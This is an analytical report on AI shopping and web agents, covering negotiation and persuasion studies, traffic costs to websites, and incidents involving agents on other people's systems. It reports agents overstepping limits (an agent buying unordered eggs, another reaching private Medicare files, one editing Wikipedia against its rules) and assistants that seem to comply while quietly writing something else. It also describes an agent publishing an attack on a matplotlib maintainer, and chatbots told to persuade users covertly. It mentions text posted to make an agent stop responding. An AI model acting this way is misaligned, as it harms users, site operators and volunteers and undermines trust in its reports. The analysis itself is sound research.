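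More capable models generally got better deals as both buyers and sellers, but the seller's model affected the discount more. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, discounts differed by only 2.6 percentage points between the best and worst buyers, compared with 14.9 points between sellers when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. If this holds in real markets, a shop gains more from using a better agent than a customer does.

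Zhu and colleagues told every buying agent to get the lowest possible price. Some broke their instructions by exceeding the budget or paying more than the retail price. Others stayed within budget, but those with large budgets settled sooner and got smaller discounts on the same products. A user who sets a generous limit to avoid being bothered could therefore pay more.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a test with real people and belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees, each with a $100 budget, about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then traded for them in the company's chat software without consulting them again. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once and carried out the trades from one of them. In two of the versions, each participant had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude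 Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable.

On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, the same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Unlike in Zhu and colleagues' simulation, a weak agent cost buyers about as much as it cost sellers, perhaps because coworkers selling used goods have less of an advantage over their buyers than a shop has over its customers.

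The participants hardly noticed the difference between the agents. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave deals made by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. Users also couldn't make up for a weak agent by telling it to bargain hard, since aggressive instructions had no significant effect once Anthropic accounted for the higher prices those users had asked for.

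The volunteers worked for the company that made the agents, and a difference of a couple of dollars on a second-hand item is easy to overlook. Neither study compared the agents with users bargaining for themselves. People differ in how well they haggle, and many dislike it, so even Haiku may have got some participants better deals than they would have got on their own. Of the participants, 46% said they would pay for such a service.

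### When the provider profits from the choice

An agent's provider can build a preference into it, while sellers have to influence it from outside. Meta plans to take a small fee on purchases through Muse. An equal fee on every purchase would give Meta a reason to encourage spending, but not to favour one shop over another. Advertising, or higher fees from some sellers, would also give it a reason to favour particular shops.

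In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro compared this kind of influence with shopping without an agent. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so a reader unaffected by promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b.

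| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, in neutral language | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

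Accuracy here is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero.

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself, since the gap between 22.4% and 26.8% was not statistically significant. Instructing the models to persuade had a large effect, which was similar for all five. A provider that only sells the top position in a list may therefore steer its users about as much as a search page does, but one that has its agent argue for the advertiser's product could steer them far more. Labelling advertisements, the usual remedy, did not significantly reduce the effect.

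The comparison probably makes ordinary shopping look more neutral than it is. The search page promoted random books with no sales pitch, while real shops use targeted, persuasive advertisements. It also isn't clear that the participants were worse off. When Salvi and colleagues offered them a dollar instead of the book, about a third kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about five percentage points in the groups with a persuading chatbot, and most who had kept their book still wanted it. People can be content with a choice that somebody else has steered. The steering still matters for the participants' autonomy, even if it left them no worse off, because they had no chance to decide how much weight to give the chatbot's advice.

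The participants also made the final choice themselves. A web agent that places orders on its own could favour a sponsor without persuading anyone. It could also influence its user earlier, through the questions it asks. If it asks about battery life but never about price, the user's answers will point towards certain products. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines that possibility, but only with simulated shoppers.

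These experiments show what a provider could do. The researchers wrote the sales instructions themselves and did not audit any commercial agent to see whether it favours its provider's partners.

### Agents that work only for the user

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar argue that most people will by default get a "platform agent", which a large company controls and designs to serve its own interests. Such companies already have the users, data and money, and will expect a return on their AI spending. The alternative is an "agent advocate", which acts only for its user, as a lawyer acts for a client. It might run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud.

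One position paper argues, without offering measurements, that platform agents will steer people more than today's platforms do. A recommendation system makes statistical guesses from the behaviour of billions of people, whereas an agent that handles one person's email, shopping and reading could learn what influences that person. Today, a determined shopper can also research a product independently or deal directly with the seller. Someone who leaves shopping to an agent will do this less often, and may hesitate to switch to another agent that knows nothing about them.

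Kapoor and colleagues want governments to provide computing power and open AI models, so that small companies can build advocates without depending on a platform's technology. But an advocate built on an open model could have the same bias towards the top row as any other agent, and they accept that nobody yet knows how to make agents reliably loyal. Fraudsters can use open models too, and if these models lag behind commercial ones, people who choose an advocate may get worse prices, as Haiku's users did.

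The paper also calls for open standards for how agents prove their identity, communicate and settle transactions, and for independent clearing houses to check transactions for fraud and collusion. These clearing houses might become the new platforms. The paper argues that platforms owe their position to bundling many functions, while a clearing house would perform just one. This is only partly reassuring, because a single function can confer a lot of power if nobody can trade without it. The paper also concedes that earlier attempts to decentralise online services have often failed.

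Their remaining proposal is to regulate the market. Regulators could forbid dominant platforms from blocking users' agents, perhaps require them to offer agents a direct data connection, and ensure that users can take their data to a competing provider. Site operators can object that such rules override their right to decide who uses their service, an issue that also arises in Amazon's suit against Perplexity. The United States has also largely avoided regulating platform companies, and even with such rules, many people may prefer a platform's agent because it is convenient and has a large security team behind it.

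A company that builds advocates will be under the same commercial pressure as everyone else, and could start selling influence once it has enough users. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that the two kinds of agent are ends of a spectrum and that it is worth moving as far towards advocates as safety allows. This seems reasonable, but it makes the choice of provider less clear-cut than the paper's title suggests. A user would need to know where on the spectrum an agent lies, but Salvi and colleagues' participants were poor at telling when a chatbot was promoting something.

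### Vague requests and outdated information

When a user leaves a choice open, even an agent with no commercial interests has to pick something. Allouah and colleagues' standard instruction asked only for a good product for a typical person. Given the same fitness watches, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit model 45% of the time, compared with about 25% each for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of the three ever picked certain brands of stapler. Two people with the same vague wish may therefore end up with different watches just because they use different agents.

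A user with no preference loses nothing when an agent chooses from near the top of the page, because they would have done the same. Problems arise when the user has a preference or knows a relevant fact but didn't think to mention it. In Anthropic's office market, an agent bought one participant exactly the same snowboard he already owned. It had guessed his taste correctly from an interview of less than ten minutes, but hadn't learned that he didn't need another one.

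More information about users would prevent some of these mistakes, and providers increasingly let their assistants remember past conversations. But an assistant with this memory may hold users to what they used to want. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, calls this "relational schema lock-in", in which an assistant's accumulated picture of a user overrides a current instruction without the user's authorisation.

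Yang first tested six models by having each discuss an employee's removal with a simulated executive for ten rounds. The executive then asked for a letter that went against the direction of the conversation, such as an offer to give the employee the job back. When Yang made the same requests without any earlier conversation, the five models tested that way wrote all 130 letters. After the conversation, GPT-5.5 still wrote all 45 of its letters, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote only four and usually asked the executive to explain or reconsider instead. Kimi K2.6 wrote 26 and GLM-5 wrote 34. Gemini 3.1-Pro and DeepSeek V4-Pro wrote 44 each, but 29 of DeepSeek's contained changes nobody had asked for, mostly apologies and conciliatory phrases.

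An assistant isn't necessarily wrong to question a sudden change of mind. The executive gave no reason for the reversal, and a good human assistant might have asked for one. It is harder to defend an assistant that appears to comply but does something else. In another test, a founder decided during a long conversation not to take a company public and asked for an email telling the board. Only nine of 90 responses carried out that decision. Forty-five withheld the email, and 36 contained one announcing a pause or delay instead.

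To see how people react, Yang recruited 360 participants to play an investor. They used an AI assistant to write a letter supporting a start-up, then learned that the start-up's main backer had withdrawn most of the money. All of them chose to pull out as well and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. The assistant's replies were scripted, and in one group it complied. Of those 60 participants, 53 sent the cancellation. In another group of 60, it supplied a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the difference. In that group, 45 sent the suspension letter and seven sent a cancellation. Participants in the second group were no more likely than those in the first to feel that the assistant had questioned their decision or tried to change their mind.

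Of the 45 people who sent the suspension letter, 34 said afterwards that they wanted a suspension, so the result doesn't show that all 45 acted against their own wishes. The clearest cases of that are the 11 who said they still wanted to cancel. Many participants seem to have been only weakly committed to cancelling, since 43.3% of those whose assistant had complied also said at the end that they would rather suspend. Because Yang asked about intentions only after the letter had gone, the experiment can't show whether the other 34 had changed their minds before sending it or went along with it afterwards.

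The money was imaginary, the task was writing a letter rather than making a purchase, and the history came from a single session. Yang did not test whether an agent with months of stored orders would keep buying meat for someone who has just become vegetarian. Checking with the user first also had a drawback. In one group, the assistant asked users whether they wanted to hear its opinion before it wrote anything. Only 61% of that group sent a letter, although every letter they sent was the cancellation they had asked for.

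## What agents cost websites in traffic and advertising income

When an agent takes a breakfast recipe from a free cooking site, the site loses the advertising income a human visit would have brought. The agent may also request dozens of pages where a person would open three, which adds to the site's serving costs.

### What one visit costs

Agents can generate extra traffic because opening another page takes their users no effort. An agent can read every search result instead of the two most promising, and go back to check a detail. Pattison and colleagues have heard from platforms that an agent answering one query may produce 20 times as much traffic as a person. They don't name the platforms, which have an interest in a high figure, or say whether "traffic" means pages, requests or data. The unit matters because a browser may send dozens of requests for the images and scripts on one page,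 while an agent that reads only the text may send one.

The way a website loses advertising income depends on the type of agent visiting it. Pattison and colleagues point out that advertisements may never load if an agent fetches only a page's code. An agent that works from screenshots does load them, but no person is there to buy anything. Advertisers might pay for such views at first, but they would presumably pay less once they noticed that the views came from agents.

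Some invented figures show how the two effects compare. Suppose each page a person views earns the site $0.01 from advertising, and each request costs $0.0001 to serve. A person who opens three pages leaves the site with

3 × ($0.01 − $0.0001) = $0.0297

An agent that makes 60 requests earns the site nothing and costs it 60 × $0.0001 = $0.006. To leave the site as well off as the person did, each of the agent's requests would have to bring in

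($0.0297 + $0.006) / 60 ≈ $0.0006

That is about six times the cost of serving the request, but only 6% of what a human page view earns.

When the agent visits instead of the person, the site is $0.0357 worse off, and $0.03 of that is lost advertising income. An agent that opened only three pages would still leave the site $0.03 worse off, so reducing the number of requests would barely help. It would help more at a site whose pages take more computing to produce. If each request cost such a site $0.001, the agent's 60 requests would cost it $0.06, twice what the person's three page views earn.

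The example also assumes that the agent's visit replaces a person's, but agents make many visits that no person would have made, such as those to compare miso prices at five supermarkets. The site loses only the cost of serving those visits. If one agent visit in five replaced a human one, the average loss per agent visit would be about $0.012, and a payment of $0.0002 per request would cover it.

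### How much traffic comes from agents

In most published measurements of AI traffic, crawlers account for most of the traffic. *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (Belson, 2025) separates crawling for model training from "user action" crawling, in which a bot fetches pages because somebody has asked a chatbot a question. At its peak, training produced 32 times as much traffic as user action. Pattison and colleagues cite this figure to show how small the agents' share is. But user-action traffic grew more than 21-fold between January and early December 2025, so a single ratio doesn't describe the whole year well.

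The gap was still large in October 2026, when training crawlers made about 11 times as many requests as user-action bots, according to Elbeyoglu's analysis of Cloudflare data in *AI Bot Traffic by Country* (2026). Elbeyoglu runs a company that sells search-optimisation software.

| Purpose of the bot | Share of AI-bot requests, October | Refused, July | Refused, October | Served, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
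| Training | 43.6% | 11.9% | 18.1% | 62.7% |
| Search and training combined | 39.3% | 4.1% | 5.5% | 71.3% |
| Search | 11.6% | 14.0% | 19.8% | 56.0% |
| Fetching a page for a user | 3.9% | 25.4% | 34.9% | 24.4% |

Another 1.5% of requests came from bots with no declared purpose. "Refused" means the site returned an error code for forbidden access. The other unsuccessful requests led to redirects, missing pages or other errors. The last three columns exclude six countries whose figures began moving together in late September, probably because of one large source of traffic.

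User-action bots make up an even smaller share of all traffic. In 2025, according to Belson, AI bots made 4.2% of requests for web pages on Cloudflare's network, and Googlebot, which crawls for both search and training, made another 4.5%. If those shares still held, user-action bots would account for about a third of 1% of page requests. Even if AI traffic had tripled since then, their share would be only about 1%. User-action bots also seem to be growing more slowly relative to other AI bots than they did in 2025. ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for people using ChatGPT, made 1.3% of AI-bot requests in February 2026 and 1.5% in October.

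These figures could be too high or too low, because Cloudflare identifies AI bots by the names they send. An agent that drives a user's own Chrome browser may look like a person using Chrome and be counted as human. A scraper can also identify itself as ChatGPT-User, which would inflate the user-action figure. Many user-action requests also come from chatbots looking something up, which may take only a page or two, rather than from web agents carrying out longer tasks.

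The averages are also a poor guide to any particular site. ChatGPT-User made 54.7% of AI-bot requests to Australian sites in October, but Elbeyoglu warns that a few large sites can dominate a country's figures.

A second set of measurements comes from Human Security, a company that sells protection against bots. In its 2025 data, as summarised in *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, training crawlers accounted for 68% of AI-driven traffic and scrapers that collect data for immediate use accounted for 32%. Agents that carry out tasks in a browser accounted for only 1.7%. Traffic from the immediate-use scrapers had grown sevenfold in a year. Some of these scrapers may be answering users' questions, so the two companies' categories don't match exactly, but both companies found far more training traffic than agent traffic.

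Agent traffic is only part of non-human traffic, which also includes search crawlers, price scrapers and programs that check whether a site is still running. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear blur the distinction in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a Cloudflare post from mid-2026, where they write that "agent traffic" has passed a historic threshold because more than half of internet traffic is now non-human. At the start of December 2025, bots unrelated to AI made 44% of page requests on Cloudflare's network, nearly as many as people did. The share of traffic from bots also depends on which requests are counted. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that bots made 57.4% of requests for web pages in June 2026, while Elbeyoglu gives 39.3% for requests of every kind in October.

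### What Wikimedia's figures measure

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, has published some of the clearest evidence that automated traffic can be expensive. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reports that bots produced about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic. On these figures, a bot's page view was roughly three and a half times as likely as a person's to involve an expensive request.

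The difference comes from caching. When several people ask for the same article, Wikimedia keeps a copy in a data centre near them and serves it cheaply from there. Crawlers request many pages that hardly anyone reads, so their requests more often go to a core data centre. Wikimedia's bandwidth for images, video and other media also grew by 50% between January 2024 and the spring of 2025, which Mueller and colleagues attribute largely to programs collecting images for AI models.

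This background load left less capacity for surges in human traffic. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. Network traffic doubled, some of Wikimedia's connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some users. The foundation expects to handle surges like this without trouble.

Wikimedia may have contributed to the problem. HaeB, a contributor to Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, pointed out in a comment on the article that nobody had been able to download Wikimedia's media files in bulk for over a decade. A company that wanted the whole collection therefore had to request files one by one. Mueller replied that crawlers also scraped material that was available in bulk, probably because their operators prefer one tool that works on every site.

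None of these figures isolates agents working for users, and it isn't clear that such agents would cost as much to serve. Many people ask about the same subjects, so an agent looking something up on Wikipedia will often request a page that is already in the cache. But on a shopping site, an agent may run searches with unusual filters or check stock at a particular branch, and the server has to compute those results for each request.

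Wikimedia wants to halve the time its engineers spend fighting scrapers and move more commercial bots to its paid service, according to *Demystifying the 2026–27 Annual Plan* (Datta, 2026). The engineers can't always tell which visitors are bots. In 2025 they found that an unusual rise in apparently human traffic came from bots built to evade detection. After they corrected the data, human page views were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024, according to Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise*. The foundation thinks AI search and social media explain the fall, but page views alone can't confirm that.

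### Cloudflare's default for pages with advertisements

Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare's default for new domains has blocked agents and training crawlers from pages with advertisements. In the company's July announcement, *Your site, your rules*, Lee and Becker explain that an advertisement signals that the site's owner meant a person to see the page. The default still allows search crawlers because they are the most likely to send visitors back.

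Cloudflare's "Agent" category covers both bots that fetch a page for a chatbot and agents that operate a browser, such as Gemini or Claude driving Chrome. Checkout actions fall under a separate category, "Transact". Site owners can instead choose to block agents from every page or from none. Lee and Becker also strongly encourage companies to run separate crawlers for search, training and agent use, so that site owners can tell what each bot is for. A crawler that combines search with training has to satisfy the rules for both.

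Cloudflare's default block on AI agents on pages with advertisements puts agents that compare products in conflict with the sites they need to read, as PYMNTS observed in *Cloudflare Blocks AI Agents From Ad-Supported Pages*. If the independent reviews of rice cookers are on such pages, a user who asks for the best one may get an answer based on manufacturers' descriptions and may not know that the reviews were missing.

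It is too early to say how much effect the default has had. Refusals of user-action bots rose from 25.4% of requests in July to 34.9% in October, and the share of their requests that sites served fell by about half. But the default applies to new domains, and established sites may have tightened their own settings during the same months. Sites refused only 3.7% of Googlebot's requests in each month, even though the new rules treat it as both a training crawler and a search crawler. One likely reason is that Google still sends them readers.

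Cloudflare profits from these controls. It sells bot management and has run a marketplace in which AI companies pay sites to crawl them. Weiss and colleagues describe blocking as a way to create "scarcity", which gives publishers more leverage when they negotiate licences. They also say that nearly 80% of leading AI companies are Cloudflare customers, so the company has paying clients among both publishers and AI companies. According to TechCentral.ie's *Cloudflare will start blocking AI crawlers by default on pages with adverts* (2026), Cloudflare is changing its payment scheme so that publishers are paid for how often AI systems use their work, rather than how often AI systems crawl it.

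Owners who depend on advertising still have good reason to want the default, and other owners can switch it off. But many will never look at the setting, so Cloudflare, which has a financial interest in controlled access, is making the initial decision for them. More than 20% of web domains use its network. Cloudflare also supplies much of the public data on AI traffic, although its finding that agents account for little of that traffic does little to support its case for blocking them.

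### How far agents are responsible

Pattison and colleagues accept that agents can impose server costs, but argue that training scrapers still cause most of the load and that their proposals would let sites ban those scrapers. The measurements support their claim about load. A site struggling with traffic should therefore deal with crawlers first, since blocking every agent would do little for its servers.

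That reply doesn't address lost advertising income, which made up most of the loss in the worked example. Pattison and colleagues would let sites restrict agents because of server costs, but they suggest that protecting advertising revenue may not be a legitimate reason to do so. A site that could recover only its server costs would get back $0.006 of the $0.0357 it lost.

They defend this position by comparing agents to ad blockers, which they say are legal to use. The comparison is fair for a single visit, because in both cases the site serves the page and earns nothing from advertising. But readers with ad blockers still see the site's name. They may come back, subscribe or recommend it to a friend, and the site can ask them to switch the blocker off. Someone who gets a recipe through an agent may never find out which site it came from.

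A site can afford some visits that bring in no money, but how many depends on its profit margin. Suppose the cooking site spends 80% of what it earns from each human visit, after serving costs, on the people who write and test the recipes. At the rates in the example, it would start losing money once agents had replaced about 17% of its human visits. A site with a higher margin could lose many more visits before it had to cut anything.

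Publishers were losing visitors before agents were widely used. Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* reports that Google sent about 9% fewer visitors to news sites in March 2025 than in January. Google's AI summaries may be part of the reason. Briefly's *Wikipedia Reports Traffic Decline as A.I. Changes How Users Seek Information* cites Pew Research Center findings that people were half as likely to click on an ordinary search result when a summary appeared. Google says its AI features have done little to reduce clicks overall.

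A fall in a publisher's income is therefore poor evidence against agents in particular. Pattison and colleagues go further and argue that complaints about lost advertising are unconvincing from large platforms, which have themselves been accused of reusing publishers' work and keeping the revenue. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to a small cooking site that wrote its own recipes. If that site has already lost readers to search engines, losing more to agents would do it greater harm.

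New sources of income might eventually replace advertising. Pattison and colleagues point to licensing deals and small automatic payments by agents, and Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. But Weiss and colleagues, whose employer profits from this market, think licensing is unlikely to fully replace what publishers have lost. Companies still negotiate most deals individually, which suits a large newspaper group better than an individual blogger.

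### Which sites lose and which gain

Free sites that depend on advertising have the most to lose, especially when a short answer can replace a visit, as with recipes, product reviews and travel tips. Review sites may also lose the commission they earn when readers follow their links to a shop, because an agent can use a review to choose a product and then go to the shop directly.

Wikipedia has no advertisements, but it depends on human visitors for donations and edits. In its draft plan for 2026–27, the Wikimedia Foundation estimates that about 1.5 billion people read its sites each month, of whom roughly one in 200 donates and one in 5,000 edits. A user who gets a fact from an article through an agent has little reason to do either. The foundation has therefore made it a goal to turn casual readers into regular ones.

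Shops are in a much better position because they earn money from orders rather than page views. If an agent makes 60 requests at each of five supermarkets before buying from one, the five sites together spend about $0.03 on serving it, at the rates in the example. Each site's share is tiny compared with a £38 order, so even a shop that wins only one in five such orders should earn more from them than it spends on serving agents. Shops that also sell advertising space have more to lose. In the mock-shop experiment by Allouah and colleagues, agents were slightly less likely to pick a product with a "Sponsored" label, so brands may pay less for that label as more customers send agents.

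A newspaper funded by subscriptions loses little when a subscriber's agent reads an article for them, as long as the subscriber keeps paying. But subscribers may stop paying if their agents' summaries are good enough that they forget which newspaper the summaries come from.

Some site owners should welcome agents even though they earn nothing from them. A council that publishes its bin collection days wants residents to know them, whether they read the page themselves or get the dates from an agent. If an agent also saves a phone call to the council's office, the council saves far more than it spends on serving a few dozen requests.

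## How agents burden volunteer review and overstep permission on other people's systems

Serving a page to an agent usually costs a site a fraction of a cent. When the agent submits something, such as an edit, a bug report or a job application, someone also has to spend time checking it. A language model can write a long, detailed bug report in minutes. Stenberg (2026), in the talk slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, says that dealing with one takes "hours to days per issue". Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on phones, cars, televisions and most other connected devices.

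### How a review queue fills up

Suppose a group of volunteers can check 10 submissions a day on average. Submissions arrive at random moments but at a steady average rate, and they wait in one queue. If the time each check takes also varies at random, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average time between arrival and decision as

1 / (10 − *a*) days

where *a* is the average number of arrivals a day and is below 10. At 8 arrivals a day, a submission takes half a day. At 9.5 it takes two days, so 19% more submissions make everyone wait four times as long. The volunteers are now busy 95% of the time instead of 80%, which leaves them little slack to catch up after a bad day.

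At 12 arrivals a day, the formula no longer applies because the backlog keeps growing by 2 items a day. After 30 days, 60 submissions are waiting. If arrivals then drop back to 8 a day, the volunteers need about 30 more days to clear them.

Real reviewers have more options than this. They can reject obvious junk at a glance or handle urgent items first. They can also read less carefully, which shortens the queue but lets more mistakes through, much as an agent's own user misses mistakes because of approval fatigue. People could always flood a queue, but few did because writing a plausible submission took effort, and agents remove most of that effort.

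Recruiters face a similar problem with job applications, but they can stop accepting them once enough have arrived. In online surveys, the main danger is that agents answering as though they were people make the results less accurate. These agents may not add any review work, since researchers don't usually assess each answer individually.

### How curl went from junk reports to too many good ones

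From April 2019, curl ran a bug bounty that paid people for reporting security flaws. According to Stenberg's *The pressure* and earlier posts on his blog, it paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. In 2025 the number of reports rose sharply and their quality collapsed. Many described flaws that an AI model had made up. The table combines his published figures.

| Period | Volume of reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities | Reports checked for each confirmed one |
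|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Lower | Just over 15% | 6 or 7 |
| 2025 | More than twice that of earlier years | Under 5% | More than 20 |
| Spring 2026 | About twice that of 2025 | 15–16% | 6 or 7 |

Shortly before curl's bounty ended on 31 January 2026, the project received seven reports within 16 hours, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* (2026). Some described real bugs, but none was a vulnerability, and the team took a good while to work that out.

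As far as anyone has shown, people sent these reports, using AI to write them. After a long talk with one sender he had publicly ridiculed, Stenberg thought that such reporters are often ordinary people who have been misled and might learn from it. How much of the work each sender left to the software is unknown. The end of the bounty is therefore evidence of how easily generated text affects a review queue, but only weak evidence about unsupervised agents.

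Stenberg suspected that the money attracted junk reports. But figures from HackerOne, the platform that hosted the programme, showed that reports to comparable projects that also paid bounties, such as Ruby and Node, had stayed flat or fallen slightly. Reports to curl did drop after the rewards stopped. Because the project changed its reporting platform at the same time, nobody can say which change was responsible.

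The short respite ended in March, when curl returned to HackerOne, still without rewards. Reports came in faster than ever, and they were much better. Curl received about twice as many reports as in 2025, and the share confirmed at least tripled, so it was learning of real vulnerabilities roughly six times as fast. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) says he asked on social media whether other projects had noticed the same trend. Developers of more than two dozen said they had, though he calls the poll unscientific. Maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js support his account in Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*.

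An accurate report takes longer to handle than an invented one. Somebody has to assess the flaw, write a patch, work out when the bug first appeared and publish an advisory. Several people may also report the same flaw within days, because they run the same tools. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 24 October 2026 that about ten reports were arriving each day. If each took four hours, handling them would take 40 hours a day, or full-time work for five people.

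Critics of AI have urged the curl project to ignore AI-assisted reports. Stenberg replies in *ignore the slop* (2026) that most of them are correct, and that pretending otherwise would leave curl's users exposed to anyone who found the same flaws. All of the hundreds of reports from the preceding months had involved AI to some extent. AI therefore helps make curl safer for its users, but the maintainers do the extra work, and most of the companies that rely on curl pay them nothing.

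In July 2026, curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) writes that maintainers felt relieved within days and returned to features and documentation they had neglected. Customers with support contracts could still reach the team during the pause, but no new companies signed up for the same protection.

Even reports that a project has asked for can be a burden. In late October a curl maintainer enrolled the project in OSS-Scanner, a service that uses Anthropic's software to search free programs for security flaws. On 5 November an automated email announced 45 vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found nothing wrong in three. The last report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the flaw it warned about.

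Of the 45 reports, 41 identified something worth fixing, but only 11% were the vulnerabilities they claimed to be. That percentage slightly understates the scanner's accuracy, because curl had just raised its threshold for what counts as a vulnerability. Many of the bugs were ones no user had ever run into. Two weeks later, eleven were still waiting for a fix, and Stenberg was wondering whether to stay in the programme.

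### An agent on Wikipedia

In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia articles about AI safety and forecasting, and created several new ones. *TomWikiAssist*, a piece in the Wikipedia newsletter The Wikipedian, describes one of the articles as good enough to survive a casual check. Volunteers who review new articles recognised AI-generated writing and flagged it on 6 March. The account replied that it was an agent running on Claude through OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model work with little supervision. Wikipedia already prohibited using AI to generate articles from scratch, and an editor blocked the account.

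The dispute lasted longer than the editing. When the editor returned to ask about the agent's purpose, it answered at length on its discussion page and gave the full name of its supposed operator. Another editor posted text meant to make Claude-based software stop responding. This had worked before the block, but now the agent posted a complaint accusing the editor of harassment and asked others to file it formally. Editors then blocked it from its discussion page too, and posts about the dispute appeared on its blog and on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

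It is only partly clear how much of this the agent did alone. The operator told it to contribute to articles it found interesting, according to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia's AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026), which relays an interview by 404 Media. So he sent it to Wikipedia but seems to have let it choose the topics. The agent's blog says "I chose them", as quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, but a language model could generate that sentence whether or not it was true. Particle News' *Wikipedia Blocks AI Agent as Editors Enforce New Ban on LLM-Written Text*, a summary of other outlets' coverage, reports that the operator said he might have suggested that the agent write about the episode. An editor also found signs in public records of the agent's code that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts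 to shut the agent down. It is unknown whether anyone prompted the complaint, and some editors doubted that there was an agent at all.

The Wikipedian judges that the account caused far more drama than damage to the encyclopedia. The account edited at about the pace of a person, so limits designed for fast, high-volume bots would not have caught it. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent that, unlike TomWikiAssist, had never identified itself as one. It had spread AI-generated edits over many articles, hidden where its traffic came from and ignored warnings.

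Later that month, Wikipedia's editors adopted a stricter rule that bans using language models to generate or rewrite articles, with exceptions for light copyediting and translation, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook*. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the rule, told Reporters' Lab in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that an agent can "run wild 24 hours per day". TomWikiAssist did not do that, but a volunteer community has good reason to settle its rules before an agent behaves that way.

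### An agent and a matplotlib maintainer

A month earlier, an agent called MJ Rathbun had offered a change to matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, turned it down because the project requires a person to be involved in new contributions. Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent's blog then carried an article of about 1,100 words attacking him by name.

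Some readers asked why Shambaugh hadn't accepted the code if it worked. He replied that the project had set the task aside for beginners. He had spent longer describing and measuring the problem than he would have needed to fix it, so that a newcomer could learn from it and perhaps stay. An agent that completes such a task quickly defeats its purpose, even if the code is perfect, and this loss would not show up in a count of review hours. (The project later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to justify the change, whoever wrote it.)

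The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. They said they had neither ordered the article nor read it before it appeared, and that they usually answered the agent's questions with a few words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". They kept the agent running for six days after the attack. They also shared the file that set its personality, which included instructions not to "stand down" and to "call things out". The agent could edit this file, and the operator claimed not to know when some of the more combative lines were added.

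Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the article without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. The agent was active for 59 hours without a break and posted long texts faster than a person could have researched and written them, which supports the first possibility. But nobody can verify an anonymous operator's story, and there are no logs of what the agent did outside GitHub, the site that hosts the code. These odds are one careful person's judgement, and he was the target. Even if the agent acted without direction, the operator chose to let it publish the article unread, so that wouldn't settle who is to blame.

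About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had read its article but not his. He could answer because he had a blog and the story drew wide attention. A volunteer without either would have found that harder, and might reasonably decide that rejecting an agent's next contribution was not worth the trouble.

### Acting without permission

An agent working on somebody else's system must respect both the scope its user delegates and the limits the site operator sets. It can break either without breaking the other. When OpenAI's Operator bought a journalist eggs he hadn't ordered, it exceeded its delegated scope, but the shop presumably permitted the sale. TomWikiAssist seems to have done roughly what its operator wanted, but on a site whose rules forbade it.

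Users can't widen the second limit by giving broader instructions. Even the right of access that Pattison and colleagues defend lets an agent open only what its user is already entitled to open in person.

In June 2026, an agent gained access to non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent breached the limit set by the portal's operator, whatever its instructions had been. This single case shows that an agent can reach files a public body meant to keep private, but not how often agents do so.

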